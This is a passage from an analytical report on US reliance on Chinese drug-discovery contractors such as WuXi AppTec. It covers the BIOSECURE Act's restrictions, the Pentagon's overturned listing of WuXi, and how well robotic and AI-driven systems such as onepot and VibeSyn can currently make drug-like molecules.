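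One could make a similar argument about small molecules. Chemists learn by making compounds, including the ones that fail. Years of American orders gave Chinese chemists that practice and paid for their laboratories, and some of those chemists may later have used their experience to develop competing drugs. Meanwhile, American graduates had fewer junior bench jobs in which to learn. This is plausible, but the figures on antibodies cannot establish it. Chinese biotech also had government support, a large home market and scientists returning from abroad, and it might have grown quickly even without the contract work.

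The case for outsourcing depends on what the small companies would have done without it. Some would have hired American chemists, made fewer analogs and taken longer. Others would never have raised enough money to begin. No one can say how many drugs would never have been started, but for a company with one lead and two years of funding, cheaper chemistry could determine whether it reached a preclinical candidate. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026), an analysts' note, makes a similar argument about the present, predicting that American restrictions will hurt American drug innovation, by cutting off cost-efficient services, more than they hurt China's progress.

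Both arguments can be right, because the benefits and harms fell on different people. Each biotech got cheaper compounds and had no reason to pay extra to keep a laboratory open in New Jersey or California for the industry's future use. The loss of spare capacity became a problem only once most companies had made the same choice. Their individual decisions are hard to call mistaken, given what they could afford. The criticism applies more strongly to the industry and the government, which let so much of the work concentrate in one country without maintaining an alternative. But an alternative would have needed either a subsidy or a cheaper way to do the chemistry, which Warp hopes to provide.

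## What has Washington done about Chinese drug contractors, and on what grounds?

The federal government has done more to discourage the use of Chinese contractors than to pay for laboratories that could replace them. Its main measure, the BIOSECURE Act of December 2025, restricts federal contracts and grants that involve biotechnology companies on a government list. In June 2026 the Pentagon named WuXi AppTec a Chinese military company, which could have put it on that list. A federal judge blocked the designation in August, and the Pentagon withdrew it in November. American companies can still hire WuXi to make analogs, and they could keep doing so with private money even if the government listed it.

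Officials and members of Congress have raised three concerns about the contractors: that they have ties to China's military, that they put Americans' data and companies' trade secrets at risk, and that Beijing could exploit the industry's dependence on them. Each concern needs its own evidence, because a contractor with no military ties could still be risky to depend on.

### Alleged military ties

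The Pentagon keeps the Section 1260H list of companies it says are Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Congress created the list in 2021 and widened it in December 2024. A company now qualifies if it is "affiliated with" the Chinese military or certain state bodies. The statute defines this as a close formal or informal association, so a company can qualify without making weapons or taking military orders.

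When the Pentagon listed WuXi, it published a one-sentence justification, alleging that WuXi was indirectly owned by SASAC, the commission that manages China's central state companies, and indirectly affiliated with both the army and SASTIND, the agency that oversees defense science. The evidence became public only through WuXi's lawsuit. According to the judge's opinion in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Pentagon officials had cited a state aviation company's supposed 5.32% stake in WuXi, drug studies involving five universities that SASTIND supervises, and one study at an army hospital.

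WuXi denied all of it. In written answers to the Pentagon in 2024, it said that it had never received financial sponsorship from the Communist Party, the army or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In an open letter to customers after the listing, it called the designation "mistaken and baseless" (quoted in Serebrov, *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*). It also told the court that its founder and controlling shareholder, Ge Li, is an American citizen, as are most of its directors and executives. Those facts bear on ownership but don't rule out informal ties. However, the judge found that the Pentagon's sources did not show the ties it had described, and the government's lawyers pointed to no classified evidence of them.

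The gene-sequencing company BGI, which was on the list before WuXi, also denies that the Chinese government or military controls it. It told the state-run Global Times that it is privately owned (*China's WuXi AppTec sues US Defense Department over being put on blacklist*, 2026). Congress has often discussed the two companies together, but BGI mainly sequences DNA while WuXi makes small molecules, so whatever officials know about BGI is not evidence about WuXi.

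### Client data and trade secrets

The BIOSECURE Act deals mostly with human biological data. It lets the government list a company for giving "multiomic" data (data on a person's genes, proteins and metabolism) to a hostile government or collecting it without consent, if the company also meets other conditions. The Act also gave the Director of National Intelligence 270 days, until mid-September 2026, to assess the risk from foreign adversaries' holdings of Americans' data.

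A chemist doing lead optimization handles little of this information, but WuXi has a business that processes patients' samples in clinical trials, and that work does involve handling it.

A lead-optimization customer worries more about theft, because a contractor that makes and tests compounds the customer has not yet patented could copy the best ones or file competing patents. Yet the Act does not list trade-secret theft among the security risks for which the government can designate a company.

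The most specific public allegation came in March 2024. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that US intelligence officials had told senators in a closed briefing that WuXi had passed a US client's intellectual property to Beijing without consent. WuXi said it knew of no unauthorized transfer. No one has publicly identified the client or produced a document, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. The Pentagon did not use it as a ground for listing WuXi two years later.

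WuXi has a strong commercial reason to keep secrets, since it has more than 4,000 customers and a proven leak could drive many of them away. That incentive offers less protection if the Chinese state demands information. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations there to support state intelligence work, and a contractor might be unable to refuse or to tell its client. Any Chinese laboratory carries this risk, however honest its managers, but the law is not evidence that the state has ever made such a demand of a drug chemist.

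### Dependence, and the comparison with solar panels and drones

Dependence on Chinese contractors would be a problem even if they all behaved perfectly, because Beijing could order them to stop serving American customers during a dispute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made a related argument in an October 2026 statement, objecting to American companies helping China's biotech industry while laboratories at home "go empty" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

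The best-known evidence is BIO's 2024 survey of its members, and WuXi's lawsuit added more. To show that the Pentagon's listing was doing it lasting harm, WuXi submitted a statement from an industry expert, who said that moving a program to a competitor could mean "in effect restarting a long, expensive and risky process". The argument helped WuXi in court, but American customers would face the same problem if Beijing cut them off. The argument applies much less to customers that only need analogs.

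WuXi has six facilities and about 450 employees in the United States, and it is completing a roughly $600 million manufacturing site in Delaware. But those employees are little more than 1% of its workforce, and the Delaware factory would not replace its discovery chemists in China.

WuXi also gets most of its revenue from American customers, so it is unlikely to choose to cut them off, though the Chinese government might be willing to make it take that loss. Beijing has gained more control over what Chinese companies do abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* reports that rules in force since July 1, 2026 apply export controls and security reviews to Chinese companies' foreign investments and limit the transfer of know-how. These rules could make it harder for a Chinese contractor to move its methods to an American site to reassure customers.

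Kevin Weil argues for Warp by saying that the United States should not lose pharma the way it lost solar panels and drones. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China held more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. No one has published a comparable figure for China's share of discovery chemistry.

The two industries also work differently. Solar panels are standard goods that become cheaper as factories grow, and a country that has stopped making them must rebuild a chain of large plants, starting with purified silicon. Chemists make analogs to order in small amounts. Ten good chemists with fume hoods and the right instruments can start production, and Warp intends to begin that way. The building blocks for analogs are more like solar components, because specialized suppliers make them in larger batches for many buyers.

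A government can exploit another country's dependence on its suppliers, as Beijing did in October 2024 when it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to ration them to one per drone. A sudden loss of building blocks could similarly stop a chemistry project, but the effect on patients would be less immediate because a lead-optimization project is years away from supplying them, whereas an army might need replacement drones within weeks. An interruption in the supply of antibiotics or their ingredients, which Warp does not plan to make, would be a closer parallel because it could harm the public quickly.

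Weil's comparison works better as a warning about lost skills, which critics of outsourcing also cite as a harm. The risk of losing skills is a reason to keep some capacity in the United States, but it doesn't show that buying analogs from China is an immediate danger.

### What the BIOSECURE Act restricts

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense law (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). Earlier drafts named five companies, including WuXi AppTec and its former affiliate WuXi Biologics. The final version names none (Arnold & Porter, *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States*, 2025). Instead, it requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern".

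The detailed rules also appear in the U.S. Senate's *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (2025), a separate bill that two senators introduced a week before the signing. Under these rules, OMB can list a company that is on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list and is involved in any way in biotechnology equipment or services.

OMB can also list a company that the Pentagon has not named. To do so, it must find that the company has some involvement in biotechnology and operates under the direction or control of the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on that government's behalf. The company must also pose a security risk because of military or intelligence ties or its handling of multiomic data. OMB can add a listed company's parent, subsidiaries and successors if they meet the same tests.

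Once the restrictions start, federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company, or sign, extend or renew a contract with anyone who uses such equipment or services to perform that contract. These restrictions cover ordinary federal purchasing contracts and some Pentagon research agreements. Recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend that money on a listed company's equipment or services.

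The Act is less clear on whether making an analog counts as a biotechnology service. Its definition refers to work related to "biological materials", a term it does not define. Testing a compound on a viral enzyme or on liver microsomes would seem to qualify, but joining two purchased chemicals in a flask might not. If OMB read the definition narrowly, a listed contractor could still sell federally funded customers pure synthesis, which is half of the service Warp is offering. *BIOSECURE Act Advances in the US Senate* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, interprets similar wording in the Senate's version more broadly, as covering active drug ingredients. OMB can settle some of this in the guidance it must issue after the list.

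The Act makes exceptions for intelligence work, some health care for government employees overseas, human data already lawfully available to the public or on the market, and medical supplies bought in response to a declared public health emergency. An agency head can also waive the restrictions case by case for up to a year, with OMB's approval, and extend the waiver once by up to 180 days.

None of the restrictions on buying from listed companies applies yet. Morrison Foerster (2025) puts the longest possible wait at about 970 days from enactment, counting a year for the list, 180 days for guidance, another year to revise the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's purchasing rules) and a final 60 days. The final period is 90 days for a company that OMB lists without the Pentagon's designation.

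| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| OMB publishes its first list | December 18, 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance | June 2027 |
| Regulators revise the federal purchasing rules | June 2028 |
| Restrictions begin | August or September 2028 |
| Protection for earlier contracts ends | About June 2033 |

The last row refers to contracts signed before the restrictions begin, which are protected for five years after the purchasing rules change. Lawyers disagree about which contracts qualify. Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) concludes that contracts with any listed company do. Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law, Limiting Grants With "Biotechnology Companies of Concern"* (2025) excludes contracts with companies already on the Pentagon's list when the Act became law. That exclusion would affect BGI but not WuXi, which the Pentagon added later.

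The Act restricts the use of listed suppliers in federally funded work. As Latham & Watkins explain, a company does not lose its federal contracts or grants merely because it also does business with a listed supplier. People often overstate the Act as a ban on dealing with Chinese biotech companies. Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026), for example, reports that American drug companies with business ties to a listed firm may not deal with federal agencies.

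### One biotech, with and without federal money

Suppose a biotech company pays WuXi $1 million a year to make and test 300 analogs. Suppose also that OMB lists WuXi in December 2026, that the restrictions begin in September 2028, and that all of this work counts as a biotechnology service.

If all the money comes from investors, the company can keep its contract, renew it in 2029 and sign another. It can also use the results when it applies to the FDA for drug approval, because the application is neither a federal contract nor a grant. The Act also does not apply to Medicare and Medicaid reimbursement, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*.

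The company could later have trouble selling its drug to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which buys through federal supply contracts. If WuXi were manufacturing the drug under an agreement signed after the restrictions began, the department could not buy it without a waiver or an exception. Congress added a provision so that a company that lost such a contract would not also lose its Medicaid and Medicare Part B payments. Analogs that WuXi made years earlier would be hard to describe as part of a contract to supply finished pills, although no official guidance has addressed this.

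Now suppose a grant from the National Institutes of Health pays for half the work. From September 2028 the company may not spend the grant on new WuXi contracts. It could move 150 of the analogs to an American laboratory and keep paying WuXi for the other 150 with investors' money, as long as it could show which funds paid for what. If the American laboratory charged twice as much per compound, the grant would buy only 75 analogs, and the company would have 225 in all.

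An existing WuXi contract might not exempt a grant recipient from the ban on buying a listed company's services directly with grant money. The Senate bill's five-year protection covers contractors that use those services, but it does not mention this separate ban. The law firms' summaries describe the protection as if it covered existing contracts generally. A grant recipient would want OMB to settle whether the protection applies before relying on an old contract.

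The rule is stricter if the company has a federal contract instead of a grant, for example to develop a nerve-agent antidote for the Pentagon. It could not use new WuXi services to perform that contract, even if it paid for them itself, but it could still use WuXi for an unrelated cancer drug. The Act makes no exception for early research. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to ask whether their use of a Chinese contractor falls within "a federally funded scope of work".

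### How the Pentagon listed WuXi and lost in court

WuXi had been trying to stay off the Pentagon's list for almost two years. It briefed officials in August 2024 and was not on the list published the following January. In October 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote to the congressional armed services committees that WuXi should be added. WuXi did not know about the letter when it met officials again in November to argue its case. On the day the BIOSECURE Act became law, the chairs of several congressional committees also asked the Pentagon to add WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics and WuXi XDC.

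In February 2026 the Pentagon released a list that included WuXi AppTec, then withdrew it about an hour later. On June 8 WuXi wrote to Feinberg to dispute the Pentagon's claims. Hours later the Pentagon posted a new list that included WuXi, with the same one-sentence justification as in February. WuXi Biologics and WuXi XDC were not among the biotechnology companies added.

WuXi sued on June 11. According to Reuters' *Biotech firm WuXi sues US over allegations it supports China's military* (2026), the company called its inclusion "the product of political pressure". On June 29 it asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the government's action while the case continues. Chief Judge James Boasberg heard arguments on July 22 and granted the injunction on August 7.

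Courts give the government wide latitude on national security. Boasberg asked whether the Pentagon's evidence supported its three stated reasons, and he found that officials had misread their sources on all three. He did not decide whether WuXi was dangerous.

The allegation of state ownership came from web posts about an investment fund run by the state aviation company AVIC. The fund had 5.32% of its money in WuXi stock, which officials mistook for a 5.32% stake in WuXi. WuXi calculated that a stake of that size would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. WuXi said the fund had bought about $200,000 of shares on the open market, roughly 0.001% of the company. Boasberg found the Pentagon's claim "flat-out wrong" and did not need WuXi's calculations to reach that conclusion.

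The judge did not decide whether such a tiny holding could ever count as ownership. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the statute sets no minimum percentage. In a 2025 ruling on the drone maker DJI, another judge in the same court read the statute to require some degree of control.

Officials based the claim about the defense-science agency on a table of drug studies that China's science ministry had approved in 2022. They said WuXi had obtained the approvals and conducted the research with five universities. But the table listed mostly global drug companies as the applicants and the universities' hospitals as the study sites. WuXi or a subsidiary appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". One entry named the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's reasoning would make Michigan a Chinese military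 company too.

The alleged army tie depended on one entry in the same table. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk had applied to run a study at the army's general hospital, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of the study's three outside laboratories. The judge wrote that a laboratory's work for such a study might be relevant to its military ties, but that the Pentagon had to describe the work accurately and explain why it amounted to a close association.

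WuXi also had to show harm that winning the case later could not undo. Within weeks of the listing, one American customer paused all dealings with it, others stopped giving it new work, and two ended or redirected programs, citing their need for government funding. A supplier suspended shipments. The government replied that the losses were small compared with WuXi's annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg found that the losses were growing and that WuXi could not recover them because the government is generally immune from claims for damages.

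These customers acted about two years before the BIOSECURE restrictions could have applied to them. Companies with federal business wanted to avoid questions from the agencies that paid them, and some law firms were advising clients to find other suppliers. Warp could therefore gain customers from the prospect of a listing alone. But the opinion does not identify the competitors that received WuXi's lost work, and they may not have been American.

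On November 9, WuXi announced that Feinberg had decided to remove it from the list to comply with the court's order, Yicai Global reported the next day. The timing was convenient for both governments because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, but WuXi gave no reason other than the court's order.

### Whether the government can still list WuXi

The injunction against the Pentagon's listing of WuXi is temporary and could be appealed, and the judge expressly left the Pentagon free to list the company again with an accurate justification. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the order also does not bind the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB could still use its own criteria to designate WuXi a biotechnology company of concern, which would have the same effect on federal contracts and grants.

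The Pentagon can list a company for a close association with the Chinese military, but OMB would have to meet a harder test. It has to find that WuXi is under the Chinese government's direction or control, or operates on its behalf, and that WuXi poses one of the specified security risks. The public evidence in the Pentagon case would not show either.

The procedure is also slower, because OMB has to notify the company privately, allow it 90 days to respond, and review the response before publishing its name. For the 90 days to end by December 18, 2026, OMB would have had to notify WuXi by about September 19. OMB does not publish these notices, so outsiders might not know whether it had sent one. It can also add companies after the first list, and it must review the list at least once a year.

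By early December 2026 there was no sign that OMB had published the first list. The deadline was still about two weeks away.

### Import bans, investment rules and Beijing's replies

In October 2026 the administration took two further steps that BIOSECURE had not required. In one, the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from three BGI companies, alleging that they used materials from Xinjiang or worked with the regional government to recruit Uyghurs and other persecuted groups for forced labor. BGI replied that it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor" (Tang, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, 2026). The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the ban (*DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies*, 2026).

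The forced-labor allegation is separate from the military, data and dependence concerns, and the government has not applied the ban on importing goods made with forced labor to WuXi. Doing so would hurt WuXi's customers more than a BIOSECURE listing would, because an import ban stops goods at the border no matter who pays for them. Even a biotech using only investors' money might be unable to receive its compounds from China.

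The Treasury Department also proposed adding biotechnology to the sectors in which it can screen or prohibit American investment in China. *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) describes this as officially making biotechnology a national security concern. *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (Liu, 2026) reports that the proposal does not cover deals in which Western drugmakers license Chinese drugs. The proposal would probably not directly affect companies that pay Chinese contractors for analogs, because they are buying a service rather than investing in the contractors. But it could make it harder for new Chinese competitors to raise American money.

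Chinese officials have replied to these measures mainly by disputing Washington's motives. The Commerce Ministry called the import ban "political manipulation" and said it broke an understanding between the two countries' leaders. After the Pentagon expanded its military list in June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese businesses. State media took the same position, including in an opinion column in the government's English-language newspaper titled *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026).

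Global Times also quoted He Weiwen, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, who said that the listings violated World Trade Organization rules, but the article does not identify a rule. Its stronger example was the phone maker Xiaomi. The Pentagon put Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list in January 2021, and the company won its removal in court that May. Xiaomi and WuXi both succeeded by challenging the evidence in detail. Their victories support the complaint that the Pentagon has been careless, but not the claim that every listing is a pretext. DJI also sued, but in 2025 the court let its designation stand.

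### Federal money for research and laboratories

The BIOSECURE Act authorizes "no additional funds" to carry out its provisions, so it includes no money to replace the contractors it might exclude. If the restrictions begin in 2028, federally funded companies will have to find other laboratories and pay what those laboratories charge.

In July 2026 the administration announced $5 billion for AI drug-discovery research. This research could increase demand for chemistry, since someone has to make and test the molecules that AI systems propose, but the funding does not by itself create laboratories to do that work. If any of the money reaches companies as grants, they could not spend it on a listed contractor's services once the BIOSECURE restrictions begin.

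The defense law that contains the Act also allows the Pentagon to fund domestic bioindustrial facilities, Dirk van der Kley writes in *The final BIOSECURE Act*. These plants use living cells or other biological processes to make products, which is a different business from synthesizing analogs. The Senate Armed Services Committee has included more biotechnology measures in its defense bill for 2027. Senator Todd Young, who chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, presents them in the commission's summary as a way to supply and treat American troops.

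No federal program specifically for small-molecule lead optimization was publicly known by early December 2026. A federal restriction could give Warp some customers who are willing to pay more. Other customers can keep using WuXi whatever OMB decides, so Warp's chance of winning them depends on how much of the work robots can do.

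## Can robots make new drug-like molecules reliably?

Robots can already make many new drug-like molecules when the synthesis takes one or two familiar reactions and the ingredients dissolve well enough to pipette. On longer routes, they fail more often and still need help from chemists. This limits how much of lead optimization robots can take over, because a new compound takes around six reaction steps on average. Warp also wants its robots to learn from recordings of chemists. As of early December 2026, no known published experiment shows a robot trained that way completing a drug synthesis.

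### What machines do well and badly at the bench

Weighing solids is among the hardest bench tasks to automate. In an essay for the OECD, King, Peter and Courtney note that it is difficult to move milligrams of thousands of different solids, which are often sticky. A dry crystalline powder falls freely from a dispenser, but a waxy one clings to it, so the same motion can deliver too much of one chemical and none of another.

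An automated lab can avoid most of this weighing by dissolving each building block once and measuring out the solution with a pipetting robot. Large pharmaceutical labs already use these robots routinely. The chemistry company onepot works this way in South San Francisco, where Warp also has a site. *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by company employees, describes the process from stock solution to finished vial. The method fails if a building block won't dissolve or breaks down in solution. Thick liquids can also leave the dose short, because they enter a pipette slowly and cling to its walls.

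A robot that could weigh powders as a chemist does would remove some of those limits. *Labimus* (2026) tests this with a simulated humanoid. The results so far cover opening and closing a door, pressing the balance's tare button, and placing an object within 15 millimeters of the center of the pan. They don't include scooping powder or the complete weighing procedure.

Some reagents react with oxygen or moisture in the air. A machine can handle them inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with inert gas, and onepot keeps a pipetting robot in one for the reactions that need it. A lab without suitable equipment has to give the work to a person. *Vibe synthesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeSyn, a Chinese system in which AI agents built on a language model plan each step and send instructions to automated devices. During a ten-step synthesis of catharanthine, a precursor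 of several anticancer drugs, VibeSyn assigned the seventh step to a chemist because the devices could not handle the corrosive, moisture-sensitive iodine reagents.

Heating is much easier, because a heating block with a temperature controller can hold a reaction at 80°C overnight without attention. Knowing when to stop is harder. In another VibeSyn experiment, the published time for a light-driven reaction was a poor guide because lamps and vessels differ between labs, so the software checked a photograph of the mixture every two hours. It ended the reaction after 14 hours, when the yellow solution had turned almost colorless. This worked because the iron catalyst changes color as the reaction finishes, but many reactions give no visible signal like this.

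In an extraction, a machine can drain one layer of liquid from another if there is a clean boundary between them. Sometimes the liquids form an emulsion, a cloudy mixture with no such boundary. VibeSyn tests each extraction on a small sample before risking the whole batch. When a 2-milliliter sample of the light-driven reaction formed an emulsion, the software replaced the plain water with brine and dilute acid, and the sample separated into two clear layers.

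Filtration is quick when the solid forms coarse crystals, but fine particles clog the filter or the tubing that leads to it. The first catharanthine reaction produced a milky suspension that could have blocked the transfer pump, so the software had the device add ethanol to dissolve the solid.

Chemists can make filtration more predictable by attaching the growing molecule to plastic beads. The filter always holds back the same beads, while leftover reagents wash through. *Automated Parallel Synthesis Accelerates Virtual Screening Hit Discovery* (2026) describes making drug-like compounds this way on a machine designed for peptides. The machine made one compound in three successive reactions, then made 12 other compounds. But each molecule needs a suitable place to attach to the bead, and every reaction has to work while the molecule is attached.

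Automated chromatography is standard equipment, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which portion to keep. Onepot's instrument collects whatever has the expected mass. The choice was less obvious in the third step of VibeSyn's catharanthine synthesis, where the product absorbed little ultraviolet light and the strongest signal came from solvent and impurities. The software predicted from the product's structure that the product would appear later, as a weak, broad signal. The portion it chose contained 2.79 grams of product, a 91.8% yield.

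In the eighth step, a minor impurity still overlapped the product after three attempts to find a better solvent. The software did a rough separation and postponed the careful one until after the next reaction, because further attempts would have used up more material. Chemists often make this kind of decision, which requires knowing what the rest of the route can tolerate.

The last problem is detecting failed reactions. A robot can make every movement correctly and still deliver a vial of unreacted starting material. A mass spectrometer can catch that automatically, but it can't always distinguish isomers, which contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. One VibeSyn peptide synthesis gave two products of identical mass in roughly equal amounts. The software inferred that some of one building block had flipped into its mirror-image form, and changed the conditions for attaching that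 block. The next attempt gave mainly one product.

Onepot's routine checks identify compounds by mass. To test these checks, the company examined 24 of its compounds by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and all 24 spectra were consistent with the intended structures. For one compound, the routine analysis showed a single peak, implying 100% purity, but NMR put the purity at 95.4% and showed what was probably leftover starting material. That difference would matter little in most potency tests. An undetected isomer could matter much more, and a mass check can miss one because isomers have the same mass.

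### Fixed machines, flow systems and robotic arms

A fixed synthesis machine has permanently connected vessels, pumps, valves and heaters, and runs procedures written as code. The best-known example is the Chemputer, developed at the University of Glasgow, which uses a chemical programming language called XDL. A chemist can save a procedure that works and run it again without relying on anyone's memory. *Chemical programming of kinase inhibitors in a modular chemputer-based system* (2026) applies the machine to potential drugs for a form of colorectal cancer. The Chemputer's modules can be rearranged, but someone has to rebuild part of the machine if a reaction needs equipment outside the set.

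In a flow system, pumps push reagents through narrow tubing, where they react. The reaction time equals the volume of the tubing divided by the flow rate, so liquid moving at 1 milliliter a minute spends 10 minutes in a 10-milliliter coil. Only a little material reacts at any moment, which makes it easier to heat evenly and safer if it is hazardous. Sensors on the tubing can track the reaction, and *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* describes software that uses those readings to adjust the conditions. The main weakness is that solids, such as a product that crystallizes, can block the tubing.

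One of the best results for automated multistep synthesis came in 2021, when a flow system made the cancer drug candidate prexasertib in six steps on solid beads, running unattended for 32 hours. *Three privileged scaffolds, one pipeline*, a review, gives the overall yield as 65%, or about 93% per step on average. The same equipment then made 23 variants without reconfiguration. This is close to what a lead-optimization customer wants, as long as the variants can share a route. Chemists had to develop that route first, and changing the molecule's core could require a new one.

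Robotic arms can use ordinary instruments, so a lab does not have to replace all its equipment. In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool reported a mobile robot that moved among eight stations for eight days, searching for a better catalyst to produce hydrogen from water. *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools* notes that the system took two years to develop. In later work at Liverpool, a fixed machine did the synthesis and mobile robots carried the samples to a mass spectrometer and a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, according to the 2025 survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*.

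Robotic arms are less dependable when they do a chemist's manual work. King and his co-authors describe how industrial arms built to lift 5-kilogram metal parts are used to move 50-gram plastic tubes. They say the grippers are poorly suited to the variety of containers in a lab. The science magazine Nautilus describes general-purpose robots as brittle and prone to misjudging distances. The 2025 review *Rise of the Robochemist* finds that most laboratory robots are still built for narrow procedures and depend on human supervision.

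These designs can work together. King and colleagues recommend building separate islands of automation, each with a limited job, and using mobile robots or, at first, people to carry samples between them. Warp's announced workcells would fit that approach. If Warp used fixed equipment for pipetting, heating and chromatography, its arms would only have to move containers and do the jobs that no standard machine does.

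### What robots have made so far

The published experiments count success in different ways, which affects how their results compare.

| Experiment | Attempted | Made | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting robot, one or two steps | 180 compounds | 83%, 69% and 97% in three rounds | Expected mass in the crude mixture |
| Pipetting robot, longer routes | 1,696 compounds | 39%, 59% and 78% in three rounds | Expected mass in the crude mixture |
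| Robotic synthesis from five starting structures | 454 reactions | 252 | Automated detection of the product's mass |
| Onepot's first order | 50 compounds | 50 | Compound synthesized for the customer |
| VibeSyn, ten-step catharanthine synthesis | 1 compound | 1 | Isolated product with a matching magnetic resonance spectrum |
| VibeSyn, library of cyclic peptides | 15 compounds | 15 | Expected mass and more than 95% purity |

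The two pipetting-robot results come from *Binding‐Site Purification of Actives (B‐SPA) Enables Efficient Large‐Scale Progression of Fragment Hits* (2025). Its chemists chose reactions that run at room temperature and normal pressure and tested them by hand first. They used one general solvent throughout, so the robot only had to transfer liquids. The longer routes were still less reliable, with 6,592 reactions for 1,696 compounds, or about four each. If all four steps in a route were equally reliable, the middle result of 59% would imply that each worked about 88% of the time.

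Those figures also use a lower standard of success than Warp's customers would need. A crude mixture that contains a molecule of the right mass may contain very little of the product. That was enough for this experiment, which used X-ray images to find which products had bound to the target protein. But most tests in lead optimization need a purified compound, and some of the robot's successful products would probably have been lost during purification.

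The 454 reactions are from *A resource-efficient structure-based workflow for fragment progression enables parallel hit discovery* (2026). Software had selected 590, and the researchers attempted about three-quarters of them. Overall, 56% of the attempts succeeded, but the rate varied widely with the starting structure. One structure gave 15 products from 16 attempts, and another gave none from 14. The largest group gave 222 from 383. All the reactions used the same robotic method, so the differences probably came mostly from the chemistry. The 56% average would be a poor guide for a customer whose lead resembled the structure that gave no products.

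Onepot's record is closer to that of a commercial service. It offers seven reactions. When Tyrin and colleagues wrote, it had tested three of them with commercial partners, and the other four were in beta testing. Its first order, for 50 compounds, took about 12 business days. Synthesis took only one or two of those days, and Onepot spent the rest waiting for building blocks. A later order for 52 compounds took nine business days and required air-free techniques and extensive work on the reaction conditions. The fastest order, for 30 compounds, took five.

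*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports average success rates of 50% to 88% for the system, depending on the reaction. Customers can choose from a catalog of 3.4 billion possible molecules, and onepot uses machine learning to remove those it expects to fail. This is a sensible way to run an automated lab, and for a customer looking for a first hit, one of the remaining molecules may do as well as another. In lead optimization, though, chemists often need a particular structure to test an idea about the drug. The DNDI-6510 team, for example, needed its new ring in a specific place and could not have learned whether the ring worked by making a similar, easier molecule. Tyrin and colleagues list multistep chemistry among their planned additions.

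VibeSyn completed the most steps. It followed a catharanthine route that chemists published in 1987, but had to fill in missing details and replace outdated procedures. It began with 29.8 millimoles of the starting material, about 3 grams, and finished with 160 milligrams of product. The old recipe for the fifth step used a carcinogenic solvent, so the software tried alternatives. The first two consumed nearly all of that step's starting material but gave yields of only 8% to 9%. Further trials with other bases and solvents raised the yield to 90.3%. For the last step, the system replaced several reactions with one that gave a 95% yield.

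The system recorded 722 actions during this work, of which people contributed 53 active inputs and 30 confirmations, or about 11%. That share understates the human work, because 503 of the other records were software reasoning steps that take seconds, while carrying out the seventh step of the synthesis by hand could take a chemist hours. People also adjusted equipment, weighed the products and chose the method for the final reaction from the software's options. The 83 interventions over ten steps average about eight per step, too many for one chemist to supervise dozens of different syntheses at once.

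The peptide work relied less on a published recipe. For one target, VibeSyn had to make a building block that it could not buy. Its first route produced an isomer instead of the desired compound in all three trials. The software identified the likely cause and designed a new six-step route, which gave the building block in 15.4% overall yield. For the peptide library, it recognized that the molecule's symmetry made ten of the 25 planned combinations duplicates, and it successfully made the other 15. However, peptides are unusually well suited to automated synthesis.

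The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments ran mainly on o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Current models would probably make better chemical decisions, but the same devices would still be limited to reagents they can contain, and Chen and colleagues call for more adaptable robots. Their one reported catharanthine campaign shows that the system can complete a long synthesis with help, but one campaign is not enough to estimate how often it would.

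### How a recording becomes a robot's movement

Warp's imitation learning would start from its chemists' video and glove recordings. Software matches the two in time and estimates the hand's position in each frame. It then converts those positions into ones the robot's joints can reach, a step called retargeting. From many such examples, a neural network learns to predict the next movement from what the robot's cameras and sensors show. The trained network is called a policy.

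*OSMO* (Yin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this process on wiping marker ink off a whiteboard. Most of the team worked at the Meta research lab that Warp's technology chief, Manohar Paluri, had helped set up. The team recorded 140 demonstrations, about two hours of data, with a glove containing touch sensors, and the robot hand wore the same kind of glove. The robot's policy predicted 16 short movements at a time. The robot carried out four of them, and the policy then predicted again from the latest images and sensor readings.

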